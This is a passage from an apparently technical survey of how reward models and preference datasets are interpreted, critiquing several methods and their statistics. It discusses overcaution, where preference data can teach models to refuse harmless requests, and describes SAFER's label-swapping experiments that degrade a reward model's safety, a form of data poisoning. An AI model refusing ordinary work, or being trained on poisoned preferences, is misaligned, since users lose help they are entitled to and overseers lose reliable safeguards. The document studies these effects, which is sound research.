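One of their datasets, PersonalLLM, would have allowed such a test because it creates artificial users by mixing the scores of ten known reward models. In its most diverse setting, nearly every user follows just one of the ten, which is close to the "pure user" condition that makes the factors identifiable. *LoRe* correctly predicted 93.8% of these users' choices, against 86.4% for a single shared reward. The researchers reported only accuracy and did not compare the learned base rewards with the ten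 originals.

Lee and colleagues represent each user and each preference style as a cloud of points with a centre μ and a spread σ in every dimension. A user with few recorded choices gets a larger cloud. The distance between user u and style k, in a space of D dimensions, is

d(u,k) = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / D

and the user's weight on style k is proportional to exp(−d(u,k)/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest style.

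To name a style, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten choices made by the five users closest to it and asked what drove those choices. The labels included "Conversational & Natural" and "Empathetic & Principled". Claude then assigned individual users' choices to the eight labels, and Lee and colleagues present four users as case studies. They don't report how well the labels predict new choices.

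The labels also describe the choices of nearby users, who give some weight to every base reward, so the base reward labelled "Conversational & Natural" could favour something else. Lee and colleagues could have checked this, because they had another language model write a response in each of the eight styles. They used these responses to test whether the personalised reward picked suitable answers, but didn't report whether each base reward scored the response in its own style highest.

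It is also unclear how much these systems learn about real people. *LoRe* reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, against 62.5% for a single shared reward. But when Lee and colleagues ran both methods on PRISM with a smaller language model, which they retrained in full, *LoRe* scored 60.0% and the shared reward 60.1%. Their own system scored 61.8%. If separate weights for each user barely improve the predictions, the base rewards have captured little of how those users differ, regardless of how the rewards are named.

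### Principal components as reward heads

Luo and colleagues built Decomposed Reward Models, which need no record of who made each choice. They computed the principal components of the differences between chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 comparisons, some from people and some from GPT models. They then used each component as a reward head, replacing the weights w in a reward model's final layer.

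They tested the 100 heads with the most variance, 50 components and their negatives. The tests came from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and from five categories of a dataset of context-dependent preferences. Each score is the proportion of pairs in which a head ranks the preferred response higher. As a baseline, they trained a single head on the same 550,000 comparisons.

The table gives results for two reward models, one built on Gemma-2B and one on Llama-3-8B. The numbers in brackets identify the best heads.

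| Category | Gemma, trained head | Gemma, best of 100 | Llama, trained head | Llama, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.893 | 0.952 (7, 37) |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9, 26) | 0.719 | 0.899 (10) |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.838 | 0.912 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.875 | 0.981 (37) |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.940 | 0.964 (0) |
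| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 (0, 8) | 0.868 | 0.886 (0) |

Luo and colleagues conclude that different heads capture different human preferences. They found that head 0, the component with the most variance, had the best overall accuracy. With Gemma, it scored 0.735 on RewardBench, slightly above the trained head's 0.733. They see this as support for a mathematical argument that links the direction of greatest variance to the direction people prefer.

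### Why the largest component need not be a preference

Principal components make almost no use of people's choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes their difference vector z to −z. But

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

so the average of zzᵀ stays the same however many pairs one swaps. Someone could replace every human choice with a coin flip and get the same matrix.

The choices do affect the average of z, the typical difference between a chosen and a rejected response, but principal component analysis subtracts this average before it measures variance. Suppose responses vary in length and humour, and people always choose the funnier one, whatever its length. Half the differences in (length, humour) are (10, 1) and half are (−10, 1). Subtracting their average, (0, 1), leaves (10, 0) and (−10, 0). This removes humour from the data, so the first component is length, which had no effect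 on the choices.

Real annotators are less consistent, so some of the humour would remain, but length would still be the first component.

The argument for a link to preferences contains a sign problem. Luo and colleagues consider a reward direction w that maximises the average of log σ(w · z), minus a penalty ρ‖w‖² on large weights. At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2ρw = 0

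where E means the average over comparisons. They then replace 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct for small t, without giving the value of c. Since σ(t) rises with t, c has to be negative, and the correct approximation is

1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ − t/4

With the differences centred on zero, as Luo and colleagues assume, the condition becomes

Σw = −8ρw

where Σ is the covariance matrix. This would make w a component with negative variance, which is impossible, so the only solution is w = 0. If w must have length one instead, the approximate objective is −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8. Its maximum is the component with the least variance, and the first component is the worst choice.

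The solution w = 0 doesn't depend on the approximation. Because log σ is concave, ranking a pair correctly by some margin raises the objective less than ranking a pair incorrectly by the same margin lowers it. When the differences average zero, no w can therefore do better than w = 0, which gives every response the same score.

A useful answer appears only if one keeps the average difference, m. Let M be the average of zzᵀ before centring, and let v be one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ. Under the same approximation, the learned reward's weight on v is

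w · v = (m · v) / (λ/2 + 4ρ)

The numerator measures how much further along v the chosen responses lie on average, and a large λ makes the weight smaller. In the example, this reward puts all its weight on humour and none on length.

Luo and colleagues describe the link as approximate and don't claim that the two methods are equivalent. Their measurements don't depend on the derivation, so the success of head 0 needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that both models in the table had already been trained to score responses. That training separates good responses from bad ones, so the direction with the most variance may largely reflect the earlier reward.

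### How much the best of 100 heads can show

Luo and colleagues chose the best head for each category using the same pairs they used to score it, which favours heads that did well by chance. The five context-dependent categories are small, and some have just over 80 pairs. The humour scores, for instance, are consistent with a category of 84 pairs, of which head 9 got 81 right and the trained head 58.

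If every head chose at random, one head's score on 84 pairs would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/84), or about 0.055. The best of 100 heads would typically score about 0.64, which is 2.5 standard deviations above one half, and would exceed 0.68 only about one time in twenty. All the best scores in the table are above 0.68, so chance can't explain them.

But guessing is too weak a comparison, because the pairs in a category have something in common. If the preferred response is always the funnier one, a random direction that correlates slightly with humour will get most of the pairs right. Suppose the heads' correlations with humour follow a bell curve, and a head one standard deviation above average scores 69%. The best of 100 heads would then score about 89%, even though nobody had looked for humour. A better control would be the best of 100 random directions in each category, which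 Luo and colleagues don't report.

They did test random heads in another experiment. They took five pairs from a category, measured each head's average loss on them, and combined 100 heads with weights proportional to exp(−loss). For a component v and its negative, the ratio of the two weights is

weight on v / weight on −v = exp(average of v · Δ over the five pairs)

where Δ is the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, after rescaling. The combined reward therefore leans towards whatever the chosen responses in the five examples had in common. The table shows the average accuracy over the five context-dependent categories, using the better type of random head where Luo and colleagues tried two.

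| Source of embeddings | Trained head | Random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

With the Gemma-2B reward model, random heads account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement over the trained head, so most of the benefit comes from having five examples of what the user wants. On humour, random heads reach 0.907, compared with 0.975 for the components. With the Gemma-2-9B chat model, which had not been trained as a reward model, random heads do worse than the trained head and the components do better. This is good evidence that the components are an efficient set of directions to combine, but it has little bearing on whether any single component has a meaning that can be named.

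Overlap between categories is a bigger problem for the names. With Gemma, head 9 is best on humour and ties for best on user-friendliness, while head 12 is best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Head 9 might respond to informality, which could help in both of its categories. Testing the head on funny responses written in formal language would help separate humour from informality, which the benchmark scores can't do.

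Luo and colleagues also compared the weights that different categories put on the heads. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for creativity. The researchers suggest that humour and creativity improve stories, and that some categories may be redundant. Either way, the categories don't correspond to separate axes.

The evidence for a separate safety axis is even weaker. Luo and colleagues list safety among the dimensions their method extracts, but with Gemma the best heads for safety scored below the trained head. With Llama the best head for safety was head 0, which also led on scientific rigour and in the overall scores, so it can't be identified specifically with safety.

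Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads one by one, and they warn that their method doesn't control what a head means. They also don't report whether the same components reappear in a different sample of comparisons. "Humour" is therefore the name of a category on which head 9 did well, and the label's fidelity and stability remain untested.

### Responses that are near no named concern

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked in reward models for six dimensions they had chosen in advance: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they trained a simple classifier to predict a response's label from the reward model's embedding, without changing the reward model.

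On the easier version of this test, the best Llama-based reward model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline. No model was near the top on all six dimensions. These averages may overstate the models' performance. Five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as we would expect if their classifiers always gave the more common answer.

Huo and colleagues also wanted to know which dimensions a reward model uses when it scores a particular response. They grouped the embeddings of labelled examples on each dimension and found the centre of each group. For a new prompt and response with embedding h, they measured the distance to each centre c:

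d = ‖h − c‖

Huo and colleagues interpret a small distance from a dimension's centres as a sign that the reward relies heavily on that dimension. For example, a request for instructions to make a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness centres. Some other prompts and responses were far from every centre. They conclude that the reward for these may depend on something outside the six dimensions, and that the mechanism is unknown.

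Distance from a centre doesn't directly measure what the reward depends on. The reward is a weighted sum w · h, so moving h at right angles to w changes that distance but not the reward. Harmful requests may also cluster because they share a topic. Only an intervention, such as making a response less harmful and scoring it again, would show that the reward depends on harmfulness.

Five of the six dimensions also use examples from the same dataset, HelpSteer. A response close to all five sets of centres may simply resemble the text in HelpSteer, and one far from them may just be unusual.

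The distances can still be useful as a warning. Huo and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model, skipping any response more than 140 units from every centre. The resulting model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. This suggests the rewards for distant responses were less reliable. It doesn't show whether those responses involved an unnamed concern or were unlike anything the reward model had learned to judge.

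They also found that reward models with higher classification scores produced better language models, with correlations above 0.8 on all six dimensions. But the ten reward models differed mainly in how much training data they had, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. More data could have improved both the scores on every dimension and the final language model, so the correlations don't show that any one dimension caused the improvement.

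### When annotators' preferences conflict

A single reward can't fit a group of people who disagree in certain ways, even with a perfect set of axes. Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but together they form a Condorcet cycle, in which two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

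In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how such cycles affect reward models. A Bradley-Terry model predicts a two-thirds majority only if the preferred response scores log 2, or about 0.69, more than the other. A would then have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These three gaps would add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores they must add up to zero. The best a single reward can do here is to score all three responses equally and predict a 50% chance for every pair, although each pair has a clear majority.

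The embedding determines whether this conflict remains in the model's input. Dong and colleagues give the three responses two yes-or-no features, so that A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). If the embedding keeps only the first feature, A and C have the same embedding and must receive the same score. This removes the cycle, but also the information that people prefer C to A. With both features, all three responses have different embeddings, but the cycle prevents the model from fitting the choices.

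In general, they prove that a reward's excess loss, compared with perfect knowledge of how the group votes, is an exact sum:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

Embedding loss comes from responses that the embedding doesn't distinguish. Agreement cost comes from majority preferences that the reward scores don't match, including cycles that no scores could match. Embeddings with more dimensions reduced embedding loss but raised agreement cost in experiments on simulated choices, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations.

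Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff and report that an intermediate number of dimensions often gave the lowest total loss. But when a richer embedding contains all the information in a simpler one, a reward based on the richer embedding can reproduce the simpler reward exactly, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise as the embedding gets richer. Any rise in the measured loss must come from something else, such as limited data or imperfect fitting. The agreement cost shows where the remaining error comes from, and isn't in itself a reason to prefer a simpler embedding.

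This matters for anyone who reads a shared reward's weights as a list of what people care about. Opposite tastes can cancel out in those weights, and when people's combined preferences form a cycle, no single set of weights on any axes can express them, even if the preferences are strong. Comparing named features with the full reward model doesn't reveal this loss, since the full model has it too. Personalised rewards such as PReF and LoRe can avoid it, because each of the three annotators has a consistent ranking that separate weights could represent. But fitting them requires knowing who made each choice, which many preference datasets don't record.

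## Named features extracted from preference datasets

Luo and colleagues name their reward heads after the benchmark categories on which the heads score well. Movva and colleagues instead write a name for each axis and test that name on new pairs of responses before relating the axis to people's choices.

They applied their method to seven datasets. PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness) contain annotators' choices. LMArena contains votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots. In the Reddit data, the preferred comment is the one with many more upvotes. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the preference data for a model called Tulu 3. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer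 is right.

### From a difference to a name

An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers. The researchers label the two responses in each pair A and B in random order, subtract B's embedding from A's, and train a separate SAE on each dataset's differences. Each SAE has 32 features, of which about four are active on a typical pair. This stage doesn't use the prompts or the choices.

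Unlike the SAEs described earlier, this one allows negative values. A positive value means that response A has more of some quality, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that they don't differ in it. ReLU would give zero both when B has more of the quality and when the responses don't differ. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with ReLU learned many qualities twice, once for each response.

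GPT-5 names each feature by describing how the two responses differ in five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values. It does this for five different samples, and the researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity score. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, provides the annotations for that score on 300 other pairs, chosen at random from all those where the feature is active. The test therefore covers weak activations as well as strong ones, unlike many of the checks on recommender features.

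A name must pass a significance test to be used. If all 32 names were meaningless, one or two would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

A name can pass this test without being very accurate. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which means the name explains only 3% of the variance in its feature. The average fidelity was 0.33. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because the judge chooses from only three marks while the feature varies continuously. If the feature's values were normally distributed, marks that always identified the right response would have a correlation of about 0.8 with them.

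The SAE still did much better than the alternatives. On average, 19.6 of its 32 names passed, compared with 4.9 for principal components of the same differences, which had an average fidelity of 0.13. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 names of features that predicted choices. By their median rating, all 47 names were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The raters judged whether each name was clear and worth exploring, not whether it matched the feature.

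### What the responses allow people to express

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the result of three steps, in which someone writes a prompt, a model or person writes the responses, and an annotator chooses:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(responses | prompt) × Pr(choice | prompt, responses)

Measurable preferences are the ways in which the responses differ. They depend only on the first two steps, so a developer can list them before paying anyone to judge the responses. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict choices, so they also depend on the third step.

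PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the second step matters. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew responses from 21 language models at a setting that makes outputs more random, while Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values". The PRISM responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, whereas the Community Alignment responses differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget options.

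The published lists contain 160 names that passed the fidelity test. The table sorts them by what they describe. "Form or manner" includes formatting, length, tone, directness and clarifying questions. Some names could go in more than one column, so the counts are approximate.

| Dataset | Names | Form or manner | Harm, sex or refusals | Subject or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
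| HH-RLHF | 24 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| PRISM | 23 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Reddit | 25 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 7 | 0 | 24 |

Nearly three-quarters of the names describe a response's form or manner. Outside Community Alignment, hardly any describe what a response advocates. Some PRISM names mention abortion, religion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but they describe whether a response gives substantive or neutral information, not which side it takes.

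This doesn't mean that people care mostly about style, because PRISM's annotators may have had strong views on abortion that they couldn't express by choosing between an answer and a refusal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses experiments to illustrate that existing ways of collecting data cannot capture certain preferences. The paper introduced the Community Alignment dataset for this reason.

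### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict choices from the SAE features and compared it with a reward model they trained on the same data. They also tried a regression on the full embedding differences. The table shows the AUC of each and the share of the reward model's gain over chance that the features achieve.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of gain |
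|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the 32 features, most of which are zero, achieve 84% of the full 1,536-number embeddings' gain in predicting people's choices. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier account of the method, reports only five to ten important concepts per dataset.

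But the average of 67% covers a wide range, and in HH-RLHF the features miss most of what the reward model has learned. The figures also come from a regression that uses each feature's exact value. Someone who had only the features' names, which have an average fidelity of 0.33, would predict choices less well.

### Refusals, jokes and sustainability

To find out whether people favour a particular feature, the researchers fit

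P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value and ℓ, the difference in word count, controls for length. They then report how much the predicted win rate changes when the feature favours A instead of B, with length held constant. A change of −31 points could mean a fall from 60% to 29%.

Refusals have the largest effect of any feature in the LMArena dataset. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies, and people usually vote for the one that complies. Responses that avoid sexual content also lose 14 points, even after the researchers remove every pair with an explicit refusal. The preference is reversed in HH-RLHF, where responses that engage with violent or illegal requests lose 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, where responses that fulfil harmful requests lose up to 34. A developer who notices such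 a conflict can relabel the offending pairs before training.

The 32 features differ from one dataset to the next, so Movva and colleagues wrote a common list of qualities to compare preferences across datasets. They had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed more of each quality, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the most strongly disfavoured quality in PRISM. Because GPT-5 mini judged the named qualities directly, these comparisons depend on its judgement but not on whether a name fits an SAE feature.

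A feature's pooled effect can also hide disagreement between people. In Community Alignment, responses in prose instead of lists lose 48 points, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. They use this feature to personalise predictions without using people's political preferences.

Responses that mention environmental sustainability lose 34 points in the same dataset. Movva and colleagues looked at the responses and found that the sustainability advice was irrelevant to the request. Someone who asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event got advice about renting and thrift shops, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told about hosting services that run on renewable energy. Irrelevance is a simpler explanation than indifference to the environment, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. It may not explain everything,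 however, because the size of the effect also varied with annotators' country and political views. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who asked about it.

### Names that blur several concerns

Some features have effects that are hard to reconcile with their names. On Reddit, a feature called "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while one called "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features must differ in some way that matters to readers, but the difference isn't clear from their names. On LMArena, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing" raises the win rate by only one point, even though refusing lowers it by 31.

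Other names explicitly combine several concerns. One Community Alignment feature covers the absence of "social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes". A person might like a mention of pollution but dislike one of AI, and a single number can't represent both reactions.

A longer list would separate some of these concerns. When Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to 128 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct, adequately named features rose from 24 to 72. Across the seven datasets, however, the extra features didn't improve predictions of people's choices, and a larger share were redundant or hard to name. The researchers chose 32 as a compromise, which they describe as a matter of judgement. They also advise reading pairs with a range of values for a feature before relying on its name.

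### The missing prompt

The features describe only the two responses, but whether a refusal is welcome also depends on the request. Movva and colleagues expected the responses to contain most of the relevant information about the prompt. For example, an answer might begin by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Their measurements partly support this. Adding the prompt's embedding to the full response embeddings raised the average AUC from 0.717 to 0.722, and letting the prompt and response interact raised it to 0.726. The interaction helped more in HH-RLHF, where it raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

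Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extend the method to take account of prompts. They point out that a finding such as "annotators favour refusals" could describe a sensible safeguard or a dataset that teaches a model to turn down harmless questions. They train an SAE on a language model's internal activations, group related features into clusters, and compare

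(average change from rejected to chosen response, for prompts of one kind) − (the same average for all other prompts)

for each cluster of response features. A large positive result for refusals on requests for ordinary advice would be a sign of overcaution.

They also checked whether these differences in the data predict what a model learns, which Movva and colleagues had tested for only a few preferences. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the preference dataset Dolci and measured how its responses changed. When they started from a response feature and searched the whole dataset for pairs where it mattered, their predictions matched the changes closely, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). For features tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have little visible effect.

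One prediction was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because some of the dataset's preferred responses comply with unsafe requests. After training, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests, which is good evidence that features of a dataset can be used to predict behaviour. The R² figures are weaker evidence that the features are named correctly, because they compare the strength of each feature before and after training, and a badly named feature could still change as predicted.

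### Whether the features are people's reasons

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with choices but may not have caused them. A correlation without causation is especially likely here because each regression includes only one feature and length, so the feature's estimated effect also reflects other qualities that tend to accompany it. The distinction may not matter for predicting what a model will learn, since a model can learn a pattern that had no influence on the annotators.

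Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred a response, which gives researchers a rare chance to check features against people's stated reasons. For 5,000 of these explanations, the researchers asked a language model whether any of the features active on that pair of responses appeared in the explanation. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the features were four inactive ones picked at random.

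The judge was told to ignore direction, which made matches easier to achieve. An annotator who liked the discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The comparison with inactive features also favors the method, because annotators usually mention something present in the responses, and active features describe how those responses differ. The result shows that the features pick out differences people notice and talk about, but not that those differences decided their choices.

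People's explanations are an uncertain standard. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 online annotators compared AI-written texts. The researchers secretly swapped the responses four times for each annotator, who then had to justify the one they had rejected. Thirty-nine of the 50 didn't notice any of their swaps. Some of them gave reasons that fitted the rejected response, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they remembered it without realising anything had changed.

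Annotators' choices may not always express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some annotators have no real opinion and make one up on the spot. They studied two datasets and found that, for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. A feature that predicts such judgements could be accurately named and still describe a habit of careless annotators rather than a preference.

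### Features that predict well are hard to name

Language models now do much of the judging that human annotators used to do. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same kind of SAE to these models' choices. They pooled 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM and collected judgements from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Of the SAE's 32 features, 18 received names that passed a similar test, compared with four of the principal components. The SAE features and the principal components predicted the judges' choices about equally well, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67.

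The researchers also trained a neural network to predict each judge's choices from the prompt and both responses, then extracted 32 features from its last hidden layer. These reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had names that passed. The network had learned much about the judges' preferences that this naming procedure could not put into a short phrase. Some of it may depend on the prompt, in which case a phrase about the response alone could not capture it.

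The named features show some differences between people and models. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six points less favourable than people towards responses that fulfil inappropriate or harmful requests. All three models favoured responses that stress concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) raise the more direct objection that an SAE learns its features without reference to anyone's preferences, so the features may have little to do with what people want. They instead train 20 small reward functions, called experts, along with a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. Extra terms in the training objective push the router to rely on few experts at a time and the experts to behave differently from one another.

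On a broad mixture of preference data, Movva and colleagues' method predicted 60.4% of choices, compared with 83.8% for the experts and 83.5% for an ordinary reward model. Its feature names had an average fidelity of 0.21, compared with 0.38 for the experts.

The gap in accuracy comes partly from the setting. The mixture includes mathematics and programming, which Movva and colleagues exclude from their analyses, and Wang and colleagues built their experts on top of a reward model that could already judge responses well. The fidelity scores aren't comparable either, because the names they test describe different things. An SAE feature's name describes how two responses differ, while an expert's name, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", describes which prompts the router sends to that expert, but not what the expert rewards in an answer.

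## Sparse features inside reward models and whether they are reproducible

Movva and colleagues named features from a separate embedding model, and a reward model may not use those features. Researchers can get closer to what a reward model uses by training an SAE on its own activations.

The simplest case is the last layer, where the score is r = w · h. Suppose an SAE describes the activations h as a constant b, plus feature directions d_i with strengths f_i, plus an error e. Then

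r = w · b + f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + … + w · e

The score changes by w · d_i when feature i increases by one unit, so the change is zero if the feature's direction is perpendicular to w. The last term is the part of the score that the features miss. It can matter even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well, because training reduces the overall error, not the error along w in particular. Features in earlier layers affect the score through the rest of the network, so researchers have to change a feature and rerun the model to find its effect.

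This work began in 2024, when the post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied SAEs to a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another term for a reward model). Other researchers trained probes, which are simple predictors, on language models' activations to estimate what the models had learned from feedback. Three later methods used sparse features for practical tasks, and their results are indirect evidence about whether the features are meaningful.

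### A reward made only of features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM, whose score is only a weighted sum of feature strengths. They trained an SAE on 50 million sentences of web text, using a Llama-3 model's middle-layer activations at the end of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the layers above the SAE, froze its encoder, and trained the layers below it, along with one weight per feature, on about 80,000 comparisons.

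SARM scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, against 72.5 for the best of eight other open reward models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with random numbers, the score fell to 68.4. They conclude that SARM benefits from the structure the SAE learned. But 68.4 is higher than GPT-4o (64.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.8) scored, so a reward model can do fairly well with features that started out meaningless. The layers below the encoder can adapt to whatever the encoder responds to.

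The length of the feature list hardly affected the benchmark score either. With a smaller Llama, lists with 8 to 32 times as many features as dimensions all scored between 62.5 and 63.9. A good score is therefore weak evidence for any particular list.

Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses. A larger weight necessarily changes scores wherever the feature is active, so the result shows that this feature is mostly active on safe responses. However, the other responses included both the rejected safety responses and every response to other prompts, and a rise among the rejected ones could be hard to see in such a large group.

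### Safety features that pick out training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained their SAE on a reward model that had already learned from about 102,000 safety comparisons. For each of its 16,384 features, they added up its strength over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻) and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They gave each comparison a safety score by adding up the strengths of the features that favour chosen responses, subtracting those of the others, dividing by the response's length, and taking the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

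To test these scores, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the highest-scoring comparisons and trained a new reward model. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 94.9 on safety and 89.1 on ordinary chat before any labels were swapped.

| How the comparisons were picked | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
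| By the gap in reward | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By SAFER's features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping about 500 labels lowered the safety score by eight points, and swapping ten times as many did not hurt chat performance. Choosing the comparisons with GPT-4o mini was much less effective. On the 1-billion-parameter model, swapping 5% of labels this way left safety at 91.9, compared with 71.8 for SAFER. This is good evidence that the 32 features jointly carry information about safety, but not that each feature is named correctly. Other lists of features had a similar effect. Using 16 or 64 features, or an SAE of half or twice the size, gave safety scores between 65.0 and 70.3.

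The team also used the scores to clean the data. Deleting the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised the larger model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, while deleting a random 4% gave 94.3. Some low-scoring comparisons look like mistakes, such as one where the annotator preferred advice on using a stranger's personal information without getting caught. Others are debatable, such as one where a person asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The chosen response explains the steps and warns that the law is unclear, while the rejected one refuses. Deleting comparisons like this could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

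To test whether the reward model uses one of the features, Shi and colleagues ran a steering experiment that multiplied the strength of feature 3389 by five. They associate this feature with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 chat comparisons. The reward therefore depends on this feature's direction, at least at unusually high strengths. Shi and colleagues did not report the same experiment on other features, so we can't tell how unusual an effect of this size is.

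### A few hundred directions from an ordinary language model

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used features from published SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, so the features were learned before any training on the preferences being scored. For each task, they found the 128 features active more often on preferred responses and the 128 active more often on rejected ones. They projected each response's activations onto these 256 directions and trained a small neural network to turn the results into a score. The table shows how often the Gemma version and three alternatives picked the preferred response.

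| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections on chosen features | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths computed by the SAE | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within three points of the chosen features' accuracy on every task. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the activations, which hold so much information about these preferences that almost any few hundred measurements capture it. The SAE's sparse strengths do slightly worse than random directions on one task and slightly better on the other two.

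SparseRM did have a small advantage when Liu and colleagues used it to filter data for training a language model. The resulting model scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF, while a model trained on data from a filter that used all the activations scored 78.7. They suggest that the selected directions work better on unfamiliar text. They did not include random directions in that comparison, so the gain could also come from giving the filter fewer inputs.

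SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM. Every response has a value on all 256 directions, and the scoring network can combine them in complicated ways, so no single weight shows what a feature contributes.

### Names that fit and names that do not

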